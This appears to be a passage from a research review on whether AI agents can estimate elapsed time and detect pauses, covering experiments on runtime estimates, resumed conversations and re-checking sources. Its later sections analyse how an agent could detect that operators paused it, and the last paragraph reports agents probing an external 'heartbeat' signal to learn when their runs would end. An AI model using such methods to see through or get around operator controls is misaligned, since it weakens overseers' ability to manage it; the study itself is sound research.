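With the elapsed-time tool, the estimates were almost exact. Errors differed little between the next three conditions, so the agents could estimate the time from the transcript alone. Without the time cues, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and the errors of Fable and Astra rose to a factor of about 2.6. For a ten-minute run, a factor of 1.07 means an error of under a minute, and a factor of 5.38 means an answer of about two minutes or about 54 minutes.

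Most of this error for Sol and Astra came from the science questions. Without them, the factors in the scrubbed condition were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable. An agent answers such a question mainly by reasoning, and the scrubbed transcript leaves out the reasoning as well as the timestamps, so the agent may have had almost nothing to judge from. In the scrubbed condition, Astra at first gave no number in 29 of its 46 replies, and the experimenters asked again for a best guess.

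Unscrubbed transcripts contain a lot of timing information. Test programs print how many seconds they took, logs include dates, and directory listings show when each file last changed. An agent that lists its files early in a run and again near the end can subtract one time from the other. Many of the agents searched their own transcripts for this information.

### Event counts as a rough clock

A long transcript suggests a long run even if it contains no times. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared runtime with the number of visible events in the transcript, both on logarithmic scales. The correlation was 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex, so the event count accounted for about 83 per cent of the variation in runtime in Claude Code and 27 per cent in Codex. The agents' own estimates did slightly worse than the event count, with correlations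 of 0.86 and 0.48.

Dividing the number of events by the usual number per minute therefore gives a rough estimate of elapsed time, as it does with wiki edits, though the estimate is much better in some harnesses than in others. But the agent produces these events itself, so the count doesn't change while it is paused, whether the pause lasts a minute or a month.

An agent needs to know its own speed even to estimate its runtime. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, points out that 200 tokens of code might take four seconds on one type of hardware and 20 on another, and that the model can't tell from the prompt which it is running on. The amount of text, like the number of changes on a page, gives only the product of rate and time.

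The same paper reports how well older models estimated the duration of 68 short tasks, such as writing code or summarizing a text, that took between one and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate before a task was 6.11 times the actual duration. Its estimate afterwards, without timestamps, was 32 seconds for tasks that took 19, or 1.7 times as long. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took eight. These ratios aren't comparable with the factors in *AgentTime*, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in a ratio.

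Garikaparthi also asked GPT-5 which of two tasks would take it longer, using 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder finished sooner. GPT-5 was right about two of them. Random guessing would give two or fewer correct answers about 3 per cent of the time, so the model was probably judging duration by apparent difficulty, though 11 pairs is a small sample.

The newer agents still overestimate how long they will take. On the full set of 222 tasks in *AgentTime*, the median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median runtimes were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. An agent can estimate its runtime much more accurately by looking back at a timestamped transcript than by predicting it beforehand.

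### Conversations resumed after months

Su and colleagues tested a situation closer to a real pause. A user makes an appointment with an assistant's help, then returns to the same conversation weeks or months later. Nothing in the conversation changes in the meantime. In one case, the user arranges a health check on 1 March for 6 May. On returning, the user asks how to plan the evening, without giving the date.

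The experimenters set the assistant's clock to one day before the appointment, 30 days after it or 120 days after it. For the health check, the break in the conversation therefore lasted 65, 96 or 186 days. The assistant could read the clock with a tool, so it never had to estimate the length of the break. The experiment tested whether the assistant would look up the date and use it.

Four of the five models nearly always called the clock (157 of 168 replies), while the fifth called it once in 42 replies. The four called it about as often on the day before the appointment (52 of 56 replies) as afterwards (105 of 112). These rates could hardly have differed, because the models received identical text on all three dates. The calls show that the models identified a question that depended on the date, but not that they detected a break.

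Using the date was harder. The automated judge could classify 92 replies that came after the appointment and in which the model had called the clock. In 42 of them, the model still treated the appointment as upcoming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 20 of 24 replies, and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 21.

Failure to compare the dates was rarely the cause. Su and colleagues examined the visible reasoning behind 346 replies from models that had the current date. In 342 cases, the reasoning included a statement that the appointment had passed, but 116 of those replies still contained advice to get ready for it. A longer break didn't make the mistake rarer. When the experimenters inserted a clock reading into the conversation, the models treated the appointment as upcoming in 18 of 93 replies after a 30-day break and in 30 of 93 after a 120-day break.

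Stating the consequence of the date helped most. Putting today's date in the user's message cut mistakes from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs of replies, while a note that the appointment had already passed cut them from 73 to zero in 123 pairs. If the same holds for pauses, a list of the files that have probably changed during the pause would help an agent more than the estimate "2.5 days".

With the note, the models made a different mistake. In 102 of 189 replies, they used words suggesting that the appointment had taken place. The length of a break shows only that the date has passed, and the user might have missed or moved the appointment. Some of the 102 replies were hedged, so the number of unfounded claims is smaller.

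### Deciding whether to look again

For every source, a resumed agent must decide whether to trust what it read earlier or read it again. Cheng and colleagues tested this decision with TicToc, a dataset of 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, from stock trading to tax rules. Each conversation ends with a question that the assistant could answer from information it has already retrieved. They made three versions of every conversation, which differ only in the time before the last question. These intervals average three seconds, three minutes and three hours in fast-changing settings, and three minutes, three days and three months in slow-changing ones.

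At least five people judged each version and said whether the assistant should answer directly or use a tool to check again. The experimenters kept the 3,016 versions on which the judges clearly agreed, and compared the judges' verdicts with the decisions of 18 models. Each model's score is the average of how often it checked when the judges said it should check and how often it answered directly when they said it should answer directly. Random guessing scores 50 per cent.

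Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55 per cent. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65 per cent. Most models checked more often when they had timestamps, but they did so whether or not the judges wanted a check. Stating the elapsed time directly, as in "2 minutes passed", meant the models didn't have to subtract, but it raised only a few models' scores, by one to four points.

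The models also checked more often in conversations with more turns, even when Cheng and colleagues compared only conversations with similar intervals. The researchers suggest that models use the number of turns as a sign of how old the information is. Turn count has the same flaw as a count of events in a transcript, since a conversation gains no turns during a pause.

The test scores models against people's preferences, not against whether the information had really changed. It also covers models such as o3 and Qwen3, which are older than the agents in *AgentTime*, so current agents may do better. Training five small open models on part of the data sharply raised their scores on settings they hadn't seen.

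An agent that knows how often a source changes could calculate the chance of a change instead of judging it. The results give little reason to expect that a model will do this unprompted.

### The year a model assumes

An agent with no clock and no dated text can still roughly estimate the date from its training. To measure this, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, asked models what year it was. They also gave models the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", to see whether the models continued it in the past tense or in the present or future. A model's implied present is the year at which the past tense stops being more likely.

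For models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the training data. For 13 models without this further training, the implied current date was off by about ten months on average.

The experimenters told a small model what year it was, using 351 different years. After training with such a statement in its instructions, the model named the right year 94.6 per cent of the time, but its tenses matched that year only 1.7 per cent of the time. Of all the models they tested this way, Qwen3.5-27B matched its tenses to the stated year most often, but it did so only 53 per cent of the time, while always naming the right year. Su and colleagues saw a similar gap between the date a model states and how it then writes, though neither study shows that the two gaps have the same cause.

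A model can reasonably start by guessing that the date is the end of its training data, and the actual date can't be earlier. But to estimate the length of a pause, it needs the date of its snapshot, because it would make the same guess from its training data just before the pause and just after it. Suppose a model's training data end in December 2025 and its operators pause it from 6 to 20 October 2026. If it finds a page dated 20 October and counts from the end of its training data, it will estimate a pause of almost ten months instead of two weeks.

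### Noticing a pause and measuring it

No agent in these experiments estimated the length of a break by comparing outside sources before and after it. The Poisson model shows how much information such an agent would have.

An agent needs far less evidence to notice that time has passed than to measure how much. In the earlier pool with 40 changes a day, the agent would find at least one change after 24 per cent of ten-minute pauses and 81 per cent of hour-long ones. A single change that the agent didn't make itself shows that some time has passed since the snapshot, but it is nearly useless for estimating how much, because the 95 per cent interval runs from 55 seconds to 3.3 hours.

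The table compares the two for different combined rates. The middle column gives the pause length, 3.0/Λ, at which the agent has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one change. The last column gives the length at which the typical error falls to 10 per cent, which is about 33 times as long because it takes 100 expected changes.

| Changes a day, all sources | Long enough to notice | Long enough to measure within 10% |
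|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 hours | 25 days |
| 40 | 1.8 hours | 2.5 days |
| 400 | 11 minutes | 6 hours |
| 4,000 | 65 seconds | 36 minutes |

A change in rate shared by all the sources harms an agent's estimate of a pause's length more than its ability to notice the pause. If all the sources slow down by 20 per cent, the chance of seeing no changes in an hour rises only from 0.19 to 0.26, but an agent that doesn't know about the slowdown will underestimate every pause by 20 per cent on average. False alarms have the opposite effect, because a single one can look like evidence of a pause.

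Noticing a pause is also harder if the snapshots are old. Suppose the agent last read its sources five minutes before the operators paused it. Even without the pause, there would be a 13 per cent chance that at least one source had changed in those five minutes, so one change is weak evidence of a pause. The chance of two or more changes would be less than 1 per cent. If the agent requires two changes before concluding that it was paused, it will detect an hour-long pause only 54 per cent of the time.

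Finding no change is also weak evidence of how long the pause was. It is four times as likely after ten minutes as after an hour, so if both lengths are equally common, the agent can be only 80 per cent sure that the pause lasted ten minutes.

These figures show how much an agent without a clock could infer about a stop from changes in its environment. At 40 changes a day, a ten-minute stop usually produces no changes, while a three-week stop produces hundreds, which the agent can't miss if it looks. At 4,000 changes a day, the agent could detect most stops longer than a minute. A designer can therefore rely on the missing clock to hide a stop only if the stop is short compared with 1/Λ, the average time between changes, which is 36 minutes at 40 changes a day. The experiments suggest that many agents would infer less than they could, or would detect the stop and act as before.

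### When the agent can read a clock

An agent that has one clock time from just before the pause and one from after it can subtract them to get the length of the pause to within seconds, without inferring it from changes in sources. The earlier time may already be in the transcript, in a log or a directory listing, as it was in the runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined.

An agent needs both a start time and an end time to work out how long has passed. In another part of *AgentTime*, agents had to work for a set period, and all of them had some way to read a clock. Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of its runs, and Fable in only 4 per cent. One reason is that Fable often thought first and began counting only when it first checked the clock. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes, checked the time to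 pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. Similarly, a resumed agent that reads the clock only after the restart knows the current time but not how long it was stopped.

Agents may also look outside their own session for information about timing. In a September 2026 investigation cited by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Sydney Von Arx and others report that agents believed to come from internal OpenAI runs used an external "heartbeat" signal to probe when their runs would end. This is a different task from estimating how long a pause lasted.
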